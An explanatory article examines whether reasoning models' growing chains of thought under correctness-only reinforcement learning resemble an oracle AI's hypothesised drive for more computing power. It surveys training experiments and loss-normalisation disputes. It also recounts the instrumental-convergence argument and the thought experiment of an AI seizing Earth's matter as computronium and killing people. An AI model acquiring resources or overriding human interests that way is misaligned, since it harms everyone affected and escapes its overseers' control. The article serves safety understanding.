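# Longer reasoning under verifiable-reward training, and whether it is a form of compute seeking

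## What do reasoning tokens have to do with an oracle that wants more computing power?

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. AI developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, on tasks where a program can check the result, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. The written working often grows longer during this training, as the Chinese company DeepSeek reported of its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 2025. Longer working uses more computation, which connects this training to a much older argument in AI safety that a machine built to give correct answers would have a reason to acquire more computing power, and that a powerful enough machine might do great harm in acquiring it.

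### Tokens and the chain of thought

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. "House" is usually one token, while a rare word such as "computronium" splits into several. The model writes one token at a time. Its network processes the text so far and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program picks one, partly by chance. The new token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

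Each round takes computation. A network consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and as a rule of thumb it performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token therefore needs about 200 billion operations for one token, 20 trillion for an answer of 100 tokens and 2 quadrillion for an answer of 10,000. (The actual total grows a little faster than the length, because each new token has to refer back to a longer text.) The difficulty of the question makes little difference, since a token in a hard proof takes about as much computation as a token in a greeting. So a given model can put more computation into a question only by writing more tokens, whether in one long answer or in several separate attempts.

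The chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before its final answer, and developers count its length in reasoning tokens. Writing out the work helps because a network performs a fixed number of successive steps per token, so a calculation that needs more steps has to be spread over multiple tokens. For example, a model that must answer 47 × 86 immediately has to work out the first digits of the result in a single pass through the network. If it can write first, it can calculate 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then use these results, now written in the text, to get 4,042.

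### One training step on one problem

Verifiable-reward training is reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, as checked by a program or against a reference answer. For example, if the problem is to add up all the positive whole numbers below 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5, the correct answer is 2,318.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to this problem. They differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. Each is an episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the answer that the program scores. Three end in 2,318, and the other five are wrong, some of them ending in 2,633, the sum one gets by counting the multiples of 15 twice. The program gives 1 to each answer whose final number matches the reference and 0 to the rest, ignoring the working.

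Next the training algorithm turns these verdicts into changes in the network. In a common recipe it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The average here is 3/8, or 0.375, so each right answer scores +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. The algorithm then goes through the answers token by token. It shifts the parameters so that every token of a right answer becomes more likely in the place where it stood, and every token of a wrong answer less likely. In symbols:

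change in θ ∝ Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) Σₜ ∇ log p(tokenᵢₜ | the prompt and the tokens before it)

Here θ stands for the parameters, rᵢ for the reward of answer i, r̄ for the average reward, and p for the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote. The symbol ∇ marks the direction of parameter change that raises this probability. Developers keep each shift small and repeat the step over many problems. When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the problem contributes nothing to that step.

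The reward applies to the whole answer, so training reinforces a good idea and a pointless detour in the same correct answer equally. The difference between them begins to have an effect only over many episodes. In this plain form of the method, the reward does not depend on length. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether it has 200 tokens or 20,000, provided it fits under the cap that developers set on an episode. Training makes some sequences of tokens more probable and others less so, without anyone writing a goal into the model.

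### An answerer with a reason to want more

The older argument starts from goals, and people first made it about machines that did not yet exist. An oracle is a hypothetical powerful AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a community site known for discussing AI risk, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The idea is attractive because a system that only talks looks easier to control than one that acts. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, reviews methods of controlling an oracle and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

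In the essay *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that an oracle would have goals, although people who proposed oracles often said it would need none. Very few of the possible replies to a hard question are correct. To find one, the machine has to plan what to find out, sift what it learns and search among possible replies, and Yudkowsky insisted that this amounts to powerful optimization towards a target, whatever one calls it. He gave the example of a person who hears "What time is it?" and says "7:30". The reply seems to have no goal behind it, but to give it the person turned their head, a skill they began to learn as a crawling infant, and looked at a watch they had bought. An oracle would likewise have the goal of answering questions, and this would give it the subgoals of choosing efficient strategies, improving its own code and getting the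 information it lacks.

More hardware is not on that list. Yudkowsky briefly mentioned the opposite failure, in which a naively built oracle fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions, because it can answer those quickly and with few resources.

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that some things are useful for reaching almost any final goal, so many agents with different goals are likely to pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. One of these things is cognitive enhancement, because an agent that reasons better makes better decisions and is more likely to achieve its goal. Another is resources, including computation, which a superintelligence could use to run faster and for longer. Together with Yudkowsky's essay, this completes the argument that an oracle would want more computing power. The oracle's goal is to answer correctly,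 and more computation serves that goal as it serves most others.

This behavior is often called a "drive", a term from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who used it to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom avoided the word because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most people file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. They file because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. The oracle likewise wants computing power because it helps with its other goals. It need not value computation for its own sake, and it would lose interest if computation stopped helping.

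Bostrom described cases in which an agent would have little interest in gaining more intelligence or resources. Intelligence and knowledge take time, storage and processing, and an agent may reasonably prefer less of them when the benefit is too small to justify that use. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence or knowledge of its own. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Resources are also worth collecting only if their benefits justify the effort, so an agent may leave them alone if it lacks the technology to gather them efficiently or faces rivals of similar strength.

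Whether the agent keeps seeking resources then depends on what it loses by using them. Bostrom imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but as long as the agent has nothing better to do and loses nothing by checking, it keeps checking and keeps acquiring the means to check. The same holds for an agent that answers questions. Suppose one more check would raise its chance of being right from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. If checking carries even a modest penalty, the agent stops. With no penalty, it has reason to continue for the gain of 0.09 percentage points, and then for the still smaller gain after that.

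A LessWrong entry gives a short version of the argument as a summary of Yudkowsky's essay, though it adds the part about hardware. In this version, an oracle could believe many things, but few of them are correct, so it must have some process that selects the correct ones. That process has a goal, which more computing power would help it reach. The oracle might therefore conclude that it could answer a question more accurately if it turned all the matter outside its box into computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible), which would kill everything alive. The entry also allows for question-answering systems without goals, which it treats as mere calculators that turn inputs into outputs. The argument doesn't apply to them because it requires a system that selects its actions in order to be right.

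### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

The best-known illustration is a thought experiment in which someone asks a very capable AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the points at which a certain function equals zero. Those points govern how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The AI finds its computers too slow and turns the Earth into a bigger computer, killing the people who wanted the answer.

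The example can be traced in writing to *Creating Friendly AI*, a long technical document by Yudkowsky from 2001, which calls it the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe". In this version, a general-purpose AI, not an oracle, receives a request and converts the whole solar system. Yudkowsky recalled first hearing the idea, in slightly different words, from Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig also credit Minsky in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, where the program takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. The example seems to have started as something Minsky said that others wrote down.

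In 2001 Yudkowsky thought the catastrophe unlikely in a well-designed system. He classed it as an error in which a subgoal defeats the goal it was meant to serve, like putting on one's shoes before one's socks. An AI that seeks a proof because a person asked for it defeats its own purpose if it kills that person, and an AI clever enough to rebuild the solar system should be clever enough to notice. Even a crude check on how many grams of matter a plan would affect ought to catch the mistake early. He thought the danger lay in making the proof the AI's only ultimate goal, which he said would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" by its builders. But he granted that the incentive to make computronium is general. For many goals the gain from converting everything might be extremely small, but a system with no other values would still do it, because nothing in its goals would count against it.

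A mathematical question suits the example because answering it takes only computation, whereas making paperclips also takes steel. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, explains that a machine with a purely mathematical goal could therefore use any matter that could compute. Bostrom's nearest equivalent is a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi. Pi has no last digit, and in many situations the superintelligence would have reason to acquire physical resources without limit and to remove anything that threatened its work.

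The hypothesis is no longer open. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs accepted every step. The thought experiment works with any question that is hard enough.

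A reasoning model, like the oracle, can be right more often by using more computation, and training that rewards only correctness often leads it to use more. In the training step on the sum of multiples, though, the model can get more computation only by writing more tokens in its own answer, up to a cap its developers chose. The oracle in the thought experiment gets its computation by taking matter that was being used for something else. Both might count as compute seeking, if that means behaviour that obtains more computation because the extra computation makes a reward or a goal easier to reach. Is a longer chain of thought a small and harmless case of what the oracle does, or a different behaviour that happens to use the same resource?

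## How much longer did reasoning become during training?

The best-known measurement comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning alone. Later groups repeated the experiment on smaller models and other tasks. In most of their runs the reasoning grew longer, but in some it stayed about the same length or became shorter, and scores rose either way.

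### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned only to continue text. Developers usually train such a base model next to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The DeepSeek team skipped it because they suspected that human examples would restrict the kinds of reasoning the model could discover.

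The prompt template contained instructions for the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers. One part of the reward was for a correct answer and another was for following this format. Neither part depended on length or on what the reasoning contained. The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works much like the recipe described earlier for the sum of multiples.

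The team tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent during training. When the model answered each problem many times and the team took the most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7 per cent, far above the average human competitor's score.

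Over the same training steps, the average length of the model's responses climbed steadily. The team describes the model as writing "hundreds to thousands of tokens" to explore a problem and refine its approach, and attributes the growth to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". This is accurate in that the team neither rewarded the model for length nor showed it long examples. But the team's choices still mattered. Their conclusion says the method needs hard reasoning questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. A single run on hard questions doesn't show what would have happened on easy ones.

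The two curves also cover different problems, with accuracy measured on AIME and length measured on the training questions. Both rise with the number of training steps, as would anything else that training steadily increased. The curves therefore don't show that the extra tokens caused the gain in accuracy.

The paper gives an example of some of the extra text. An intermediate version of the model was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice and reached an equation in x⁴. Then it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait.", called this an "aha moment" and started again from the original equation. The team reports that at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in such passages.

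DeepSeek's next model, DeepSeek-R1, went through several more stages of training, including supervised fine-tuning on example answers in a more readable style. Guo and colleagues say that R1 uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. They contrast this with majority voting, in which a model answers every question many times, even the easy ones. They also acknowledge that R1 still overthinks some simpler questions, continuing to reason after more tokens stop improving the answer.

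### Ten smaller base models

DeepSeek's model was far larger than most research groups can train. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek-Math and Qwen2.5 families. Each model trained on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The group left out the format reward after finding that strict formatting rules held back weaker models and often led to overthinking.

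Responses grew notably longer in nine of the ten models. The clearest case was DeepSeek-Math-7B, whose responses grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200 in 80 training iterations. Assuming two operations per parameter per token, a typical response went from about 4 trillion operations to about 17 trillion. The model's average score across six sets of maths problems rose from 11.3 to 29.2 per cent.

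The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was already specialised in mathematics. Its responses did not become notably longer, yet its average score rose from 37.2 to 59.5 per cent, the largest gain in points of all ten models. Responses from the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B and 32B models lengthened only slowly, and both models still gained about 15 points. A model can evidently learn a great deal from this kind of training without its responses becoming much longer.

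Zeng and colleagues also checked whether the added text was reasoning. Training software cuts off an answer when it reaches the response window, the cap on an episode's length, so a model that repeats itself until it is cut off raises the average length without reasoning any further. The group therefore tracked the share of answers that were cut off and the average length of those that ended normally. For most models, the software cut off fewer than 5 per cent of answers, and the answers that ended normally grew steadily longer, so repetition up to the cap does not explain those models' growth.

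Mistral-7B was different in that many of its answers ran into the length limit and the length of the rest fluctuated widely. When the researchers read its responses, they found incoherent text in a mixture of languages. Judged by average length alone, this model looks like another success. Its scores also rose, but mostly on the easy problems, from 21.2 to 75.0 per cent on GSM8K compared with 4.2 to 15.8 per cent on a set of 500 MATH problems.

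To find out what the longer answers contained, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o label them for four habits: checking a result, going back to try another approach, splitting a problem into parts and working through cases. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and going back rose from almost nothing to about half of all responses on a set of olympiad problems. In the larger Qwen2.5 models, these habits were common from the start and hardly changed. They also argue that counting words such as "wait" detects these habits poorly, which weakens DeepSeek's use of that word as a sign that its model had changed how it reasons.

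### Runs in which length fell or stayed flat

By contrast, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found that the median response became shorter during training in both models it tested, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained the models to write short Python programs, with unit tests as the checker. In some runs, they deliberately gave each question's group of answers a 10 per cent chance of having all its test results reversed, so that passes counted as failures. The decline in length looked much the same in these runs as in those with unaltered verdicts.

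Both models already wrote long responses before this training began. Early responses contained long, sometimes repetitive chains of reasoning, with paragraphs that opened with "Alternatively" or "But wait", and some hit the 4,096-token limit before reaching an answer. A response with no program received −0.25, while a program that failed every test received 0, so a model that ran out of tokens before writing code could get a higher reward by ending its reasoning sooner and writing a program.

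Meanwhile, with honest verdicts, the average test score on held-out problems rose from 0.487 to 0.884 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.609 to 0.884 for GLM4 9B. Some of this gain may come from the models learning to finish before being cut off rather than to program better. Plesner and colleagues did not count the cut-off answers, so they could not separate the two effects, and they left the cause of the shortening open.

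In *Rank-R1*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained models of three sizes on a search task and saw no noticeable increase in reasoning length at any size. The models had to read a query and 20 documents, reason about them and pick the most relevant one. They earned 1 for picking the right document in the right format and 0 otherwise. The researchers started from Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters that had already learned to follow instructions. Rewards rose throughout training, and rankings improved. On one standard test, the smallest model's score rose from 0.605 to 0.713 out of 1.

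Zhuang and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from DeepSeek's. An instruction-tuned model already reasons sensibly before training begins, and choosing a document is easier than mathematics or programming, so longer reasoning may add little. Both explanations are plausible, but they did not test either.

Response length followed a third pattern in geometry training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GeometryZero*, trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on geometry problems whose diagrams they had turned into text. Their own training method rewards longer answers, so growth under that method is expected. For comparison, they also ran plain GRPO, which rewarded only accuracy and format. Under plain GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses lengthened quickly during the first few steps, then shortened, then began to lengthen again. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's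 responses also lengthened and then shortened, but their length never recovered.

The researchers guess that response length changes in three stages. The format reward first teaches the model to write out its thoughts before the answer, which adds text. The accuracy reward then trims what is redundant. Later the model learns more complex reasoning, which takes more text, though they suggest the 1.5-billion-parameter model may be too small to reach this stage. The small model's responses did grow again under the method that rewards length, which supports the idea that they had stayed short because nothing rewarded longer ones. Under plain GRPO, the small model improved without its responses growing longer, and its average score across four tests rose from 26.8 to 32.9 per cent.

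### What separates the runs

The table sets the main results side by side. The scores come from different tests, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Run | Starting model | Task | Length during training | Score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (Guo and colleagues) | Base | Hard reasoning questions | Rose steadily | 15.6% → 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B (Zeng and colleagues) | Base | School and competition maths | About 300 → over 1,200 tokens | 11.3% → 29.2% |
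| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Zeng and colleagues) | Base, specialised in maths | School and competition maths | No notable growth | 37.2% → 59.5% |
| Qwen3 8B (Plesner and colleagues) | Already wrote long reasoning | Short Python programs | Median fell | 0.487 → 0.884 |
| Rank-R1, 3B (Zhuang and colleagues) | Instruction-tuned | Choosing a document | Flat | 0.605 → 0.713 |
| Plain GRPO, 7B (Wang and colleagues) | Instruction-tuned | Geometry | Rose, fell, rose | 48.3% → 55.6% |
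| Plain GRPO, 1.5B (Wang and colleagues) | Instruction-tuned | Geometry | Rose, fell | 26.8% → 32.9% |

The type of starting model explains part of the pattern. Answers lengthened most, and most steadily, in base models, which begin with little practice in working through a problem. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B was also a base model, trained by the same group with the same settings as DeepSeek-Math-7B, and its answers did not get longer. Answers can also lengthen in instruction-tuned models, as they began to do again late in training for the 7-billion-parameter geometry model.

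Difficulty also affects reasoning length, which grew most on mathematics and did not grow on document choice or basic programming, where a short chain may be enough. Harder questions don't guarantee growth, though, because a model learns only from questions it sometimes gets right. Zeng and colleagues found that training failed when the problems were too hard for the base model.

The third difference is how long the model's reasoning was before this training. DeepSeek-Math-7B started at about 300 tokens and had plenty of room to add useful steps. Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B started with chains so long that some never reached an answer, and their chains became shorter during training. Zeng and colleagues note that the Qwen2.5 models had previously been trained on a lot of synthetic text and already showed habits such as checking their work. That would explain why most of them had less to add.

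These three conditions overlap, and the runs also differ in model size, response window and details of the reward, so comparing them can't show how much each condition contributed. Most of the runs fit a pattern in which length rises or falls towards the amount of reasoning that helps the model on that task. The small geometry model fits less well, unless it was too small to benefit from longer reasoning.

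If verifiable-reward training gave every model the tendency of an oracle that loses nothing by checking, responses should have grown longer wherever the response window left room. In several of these runs they did not, even though the reward did not penalize length. The extra tokens may not have helped, or they may have helped but the training was too short, or the model too weak, for it to learn this.

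### Output length in released models

These experiments record what happened inside single training runs, most of them in 2025. Commercial models have changed several times since then, and outsiders can measure their reasoning only indirectly. According to Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, most recent closed models hide the raw chain of thought and show a summary written by a smaller model. Nous Research, a developer of open models, therefore used the total number of tokens billed for the reasoning and final answer as a proxy for reasoning length.

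At first, released models followed the same trend as DeepSeek's training run. In a 2025 newsletter, the research group Epoch AI reported that language models' responses to benchmark questions were getting longer.

However, newer models can need fewer tokens to reach the same score. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog summary of an Epoch AI article, compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at its high reasoning setting wrote 43 million tokens and solved about 27 per cent of the problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at its low setting reached the same score with 5 million tokens, a reduction of 88 per cent in eight months. Because the comparison fixes the score and lets the reasoning setting differ, it does not measure how much the newer model writes when allowed to reason for as long as it can.

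According to gu-log, much of the reduction comes from distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate the worked answers of a stronger one. The newer model then starts with skills that the older one had to work out in its chain of thought. Zeng and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started out more skilled than DeepSeek-Math-7B and improved without reasoning at greater length. Developers have also shortened reasoning on purpose. The same summary reports that Anthropic made the chain of thought much less wordy between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

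Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* responds to the philosopher Toby Ord, who warned that reinforcement learning improves models largely by making them think longer, and that users pay for this thinking every time. Epoch AI replies that the dollar cost of reaching any given level of ability falls rapidly. Cheaper hardware and more efficient software contribute to that fall along with shorter answers, so the fall in cost overstates how much answers have shortened.

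The number of tokens needed for a fixed score has fallen, but *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the largest useful token budget grows over time. The gain from each additional token shows no consistent trend. A new model may therefore need fewer tokens than its predecessor for an old problem and still benefit from using more on a problem that its predecessor could not solve at any length.

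Redwood Research, an AI safety group, points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that models use far more computation per task than when reasoning models first appeared, partly because they now complete larger tasks. A model that writes a whole program uses more tokens than one that answers an exam question, even if it spends no longer on any single step.

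This makes any current series of output lengths hard to interpret. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reports the average number of output tokens a model uses per task on its Intelligence Index, but the index changes. It was at version 4.1 in June 2026 and version 4.2 in September, when Artificial Analysis also reported results on a test that requires models to combine evidence from 100 PDF documents totaling 4,592 pages. If a model's average rises from one version to the next, the cause may be longer tasks rather than longer reasoning about the same question.

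## Why does rewarding correct answers lengthen the reasoning?

Answers can grow longer during training for two reasons. First, if longer attempts are right more often and length isn't penalized, training makes longer attempts more common. Second, training software has to combine scores from answers of different lengths, and some ways of combining them lengthen answers without making them more accurate. Only the first resembles the oracle's reason for wanting more computing power. Average length rises in both cases, so plotting it doesn't distinguish them.

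### When longer attempts are right more often

The token penalty is the amount of reward that training subtracts for each token. It is zero when training rewards only correctness, as in the training step on the sum of multiples.

Suppose a model has two styles for answering one kind of problem. The short style takes 500 tokens and is right 40 per cent of the time, while the long style takes 4,000 tokens and is right 55 per cent of the time. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 0.40 for the short style and 0.55 for the long one. The short style gets far more reward per 1,000 tokens, 0.80 against about 0.14, but the training step doesn't take reward per token into account.

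If the model uses each style half the time, its average reward is 0.475. After the software subtracts this average, a long answer scores +0.075 on average and a short one −0.075. Each update makes the first steps of the long style a little more likely, until the short style has nearly disappeared. The same would happen if long answers took 40,000 tokens, provided they fitted in the response window. A long style that was right only 41 per cent of the time would also replace the short one, though more slowly.

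Now suppose a length penalty subtracts c from the reward for every 1,000 tokens. The short style then earns 0.40 − 0.5c and the long style 0.55 − 4c. They earn the same when 3.5c = 0.15, or c ≈ 0.043. At c = 0.02 the long style earns more, 0.47 to 0.39. At c = 0.05 the short style earns more, 0.375 to 0.35. Developers can add such a penalty, but plain verifiable-reward training has none.

Using more tokens carries no penalty within the response window, but an answer that runs past it usually loses its whole reward. With a window of 2,000 tokens, the long style in the example would earn nothing, and training would remove it even though it is the more accurate style.

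The choice of training questions can determine whether a model's answers get longer or shorter. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. When they trained it on science questions with charts and diagrams, its answers became steadily shorter. When they added competition-style maths problems and kept the algorithm the same, the answers grew longer. The team's explanation is that the maths problems need more complex reasoning, so longer answers earn more reward. That is probably part of the reason, but harder questions also produce more wrong answers, and wrong answers can lengthen a model's reasoning even when longer reasoning earns no more reward.

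### How an update weighs long answers against short ones

GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, turns the scores of a group of answers into one number, the loss, and the software adjusts the network to make that number smaller. In the original version the loss is

L = −(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ Aᵢ qᵢₜ

Here G is the number of answers in the group, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i, and Aᵢ is the answer's score. The term qᵢₜ is the probability that the adjusted network gives to token t, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the answer. To lower L, the software raises q for tokens in answers with positive scores and lowers it for tokens in answers with negative ones. (GRPO also limits how far each q can move in one update, which the formula leaves out.)

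GRPO's score differs slightly from the one in the simple recipe. After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the group's rewards vary. When three of eight answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.484, so a right answer scores 0.625/0.484 = +1.291 and a wrong one scores −0.375/0.484 = −0.775.

The factor 1/Tᵢ averages over the tokens of each answer. Without it, the loss is a plain sum:

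L = −(1/G) Σᵢ Σₜ Aᵢ qᵢₜ

Developers usually divide this sum by a constant, or by the total number of tokens in the group, to keep its size manageable. That doesn't change how much one answer in the group counts relative to another. The table shows what each version does to two wrong answers, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 4,000, omitting their shared factor of 1/G.

| Loss | Length of the wrong answer | Push on each token | Total push on the answer |
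|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by length | 1,000 tokens | −0.000775 | −0.775 |
| Divided by length | 4,000 tokens | −0.000194 | −0.775 |
| Summed over tokens | 1,000 tokens | −0.775 | −775 |
| Summed over tokens | 4,000 tokens | −0.775 | −3,100 |

Dividing by length gives every answer the same total weight, so each token in a longer answer gets less. Summing over tokens gives every token the same weight, so a longer answer gets more in total.

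The push per token matters when the model is choosing whether to stop. If it is 1,000 tokens into a failed attempt, it might stop there or continue for another 3,000 tokens and still get the answer wrong. With division, the token that ended the short answer gets a push of −0.000775, while the token that carried the long answer past the same point gets −0.000194. The update discourages stopping four times as strongly as continuing, so the model drifts towards continuing. With summing, both tokens get −0.775, so the update favors neither choice.

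For right answers the signs reverse. Division then rewards an early stop four times as strongly as a late one, which shortens answers. The overall effect of division on length therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. Liu, Yin and colleagues also conclude that low accuracy lengthens answers and high accuracy shortens them.

### The dispute over dividing by length

This asymmetry is the basis of the best-known challenge to DeepSeek's curve. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that some of the growth in length that people took as a sign of deeper reasoning may come from the division by length in GRPO's loss. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes this division and the division by the standard deviation.

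They compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, using competition maths problems and a reward of 1 or 0 for correctness. Answers lengthened under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept lengthening after reward gains slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On test problems, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers and maintained accuracy. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had extra training on maths text, GRPO raised length and accuracy together, as in DeepSeek's run, and Dr. GRPO again removed much of the growth in length. The growth that remained under Dr. GRPO is better evidence that longer answers were earning more reward.

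Liu and colleagues found this division by length in the loss code of five widely used open-source training projects, including an earlier project by the *SimpleRL-Zoo* group. All five used an algorithm whose published formula contains no such division. The researchers suspect programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, where it does no harm because every text has the same length.

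A much larger experiment found the reverse. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a base model with a trillion parameters and tested their design choices on a smaller model with 104 billion. On the smaller model, reasoning grew substantially with the summed loss and stayed the same length with the divided loss. They attribute this to long correct answers getting a stronger total push when the loss adds up all their tokens. They used the summed loss in the first stage of training because base models write short answers and they wanted longer ones. Once the model reasoned at length, they switched to the divided loss to stop further growth.

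Liu, Yin and colleagues also found that removing the effect of the division lengthened answers. They started from GSPO, a variant of GRPO that adjusts whole answers at once and still includes the division, which they cancelled by multiplying each answer's loss by its length. On held-out questions, the average answer grew from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 6,757 to 11,014 for a 30-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose, from 11.8 to 14.7 per cent for the smaller model and from 76.7 to 83.6 per cent for the larger, so some of the added length may have been useful.

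The disagreement also appears in practical advice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends dividing by length when answers get longer but accuracy stays flat. The guide describes this as removing the bias that Dr. GRPO was built to remove, but Dr. GRPO takes that division out.

Both results can be right if the long answers in the two experiments were of different kinds. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) works out how each loss weights right answers against wrong ones. In the group with three right answers out of eight, the right answers have a combined score of 3 × 1.291 = 3.87, and the wrong ones 5 × 0.775, which is also 3.87. Right and wrong answers therefore always carry equal weight under the divided loss. The summed loss multiplies each side's weight by its average length. If right answers average 4,000 tokens and wrong ones 1,000,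 the right answers carry four times the weight, and the update mostly encourages the model to write more like the long right answers. If the lengths are reversed, the update mostly discourages long wrong answers.

In small models trained with GRPO, wrong answers are often longer than correct ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and most of the excess length in the experiments by Liu, Chen and colleagues was in wrong answers. Summing would then shorten answers. The base model in *Ring-Zero* wrote briefly, and its rare long attempts may have been the ones that succeeded, in which case summing would lengthen answers. This explanation fits both findings, but it is an inference. The experiments also differed in that the *Ring-Zero* test model was about seventy times larger and its training kept the group-normalized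 scores that Dr. GRPO changes.

Neither loss is clearly better for accuracy. Huang and colleagues compared them on two models and two sets of maths problems. The divided loss gave higher final accuracy in three of the four cases, by 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points, and the summed loss was 1.2 points higher in the other. Their compromise averages over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each group. It had the highest final accuracy in three of the four cases, mostly by small margins.

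### Wrong answers and the decision to stop

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) go further in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that the growth in length comes mainly from how the algorithm reduces its loss and is separate from the gains in accuracy. They support this with three theorems, one about PPO and two mainly about GRPO.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is an older algorithm than GRPO. Instead of comparing answers in a group, it trains a second network to predict, at each token, how much reward the answer will earn. The score of a token depends on how far the outcome differs from those predictions, and a setting called λ, usually 0.95, determines how far back from the end of the answer a surprise counts. The theorem covers an answer of T tokens that earns its reward only at the end. If λ is below 1 and T is large, the average loss is proportional to

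−R / (T(1 − λ))

plus an error term that does not grow with T. R is the final reward minus the reward that the second network predicted just before the end. With λ at 0.95, 1/(1 − λ) is 20. A wrong answer with R = −0.5 then contributes a loss of 0.01 if it has 1,000 tokens and 0.0025 if it has 4,000, so the longer wrong answer gives a smaller loss. A right answer with R = +1 contributes −0.02 at 1,000 tokens and −0.005 at 4,000, so the shorter right answer gives the lower loss. Setting λ to 1 removes length from the main term, but the errors in the predictions then add up with length, which makes training noisy.

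To test this, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it had failed to solve in a large number of attempts. Every answer received a reward of −0.5. The answers grew longer as the loss fell. This doesn't establish that reducing the loss drove the growth, because under the formula the loss shrinks with length whatever causes the lengthening. But the model was never right, so greater accuracy can't explain why it wrote more.

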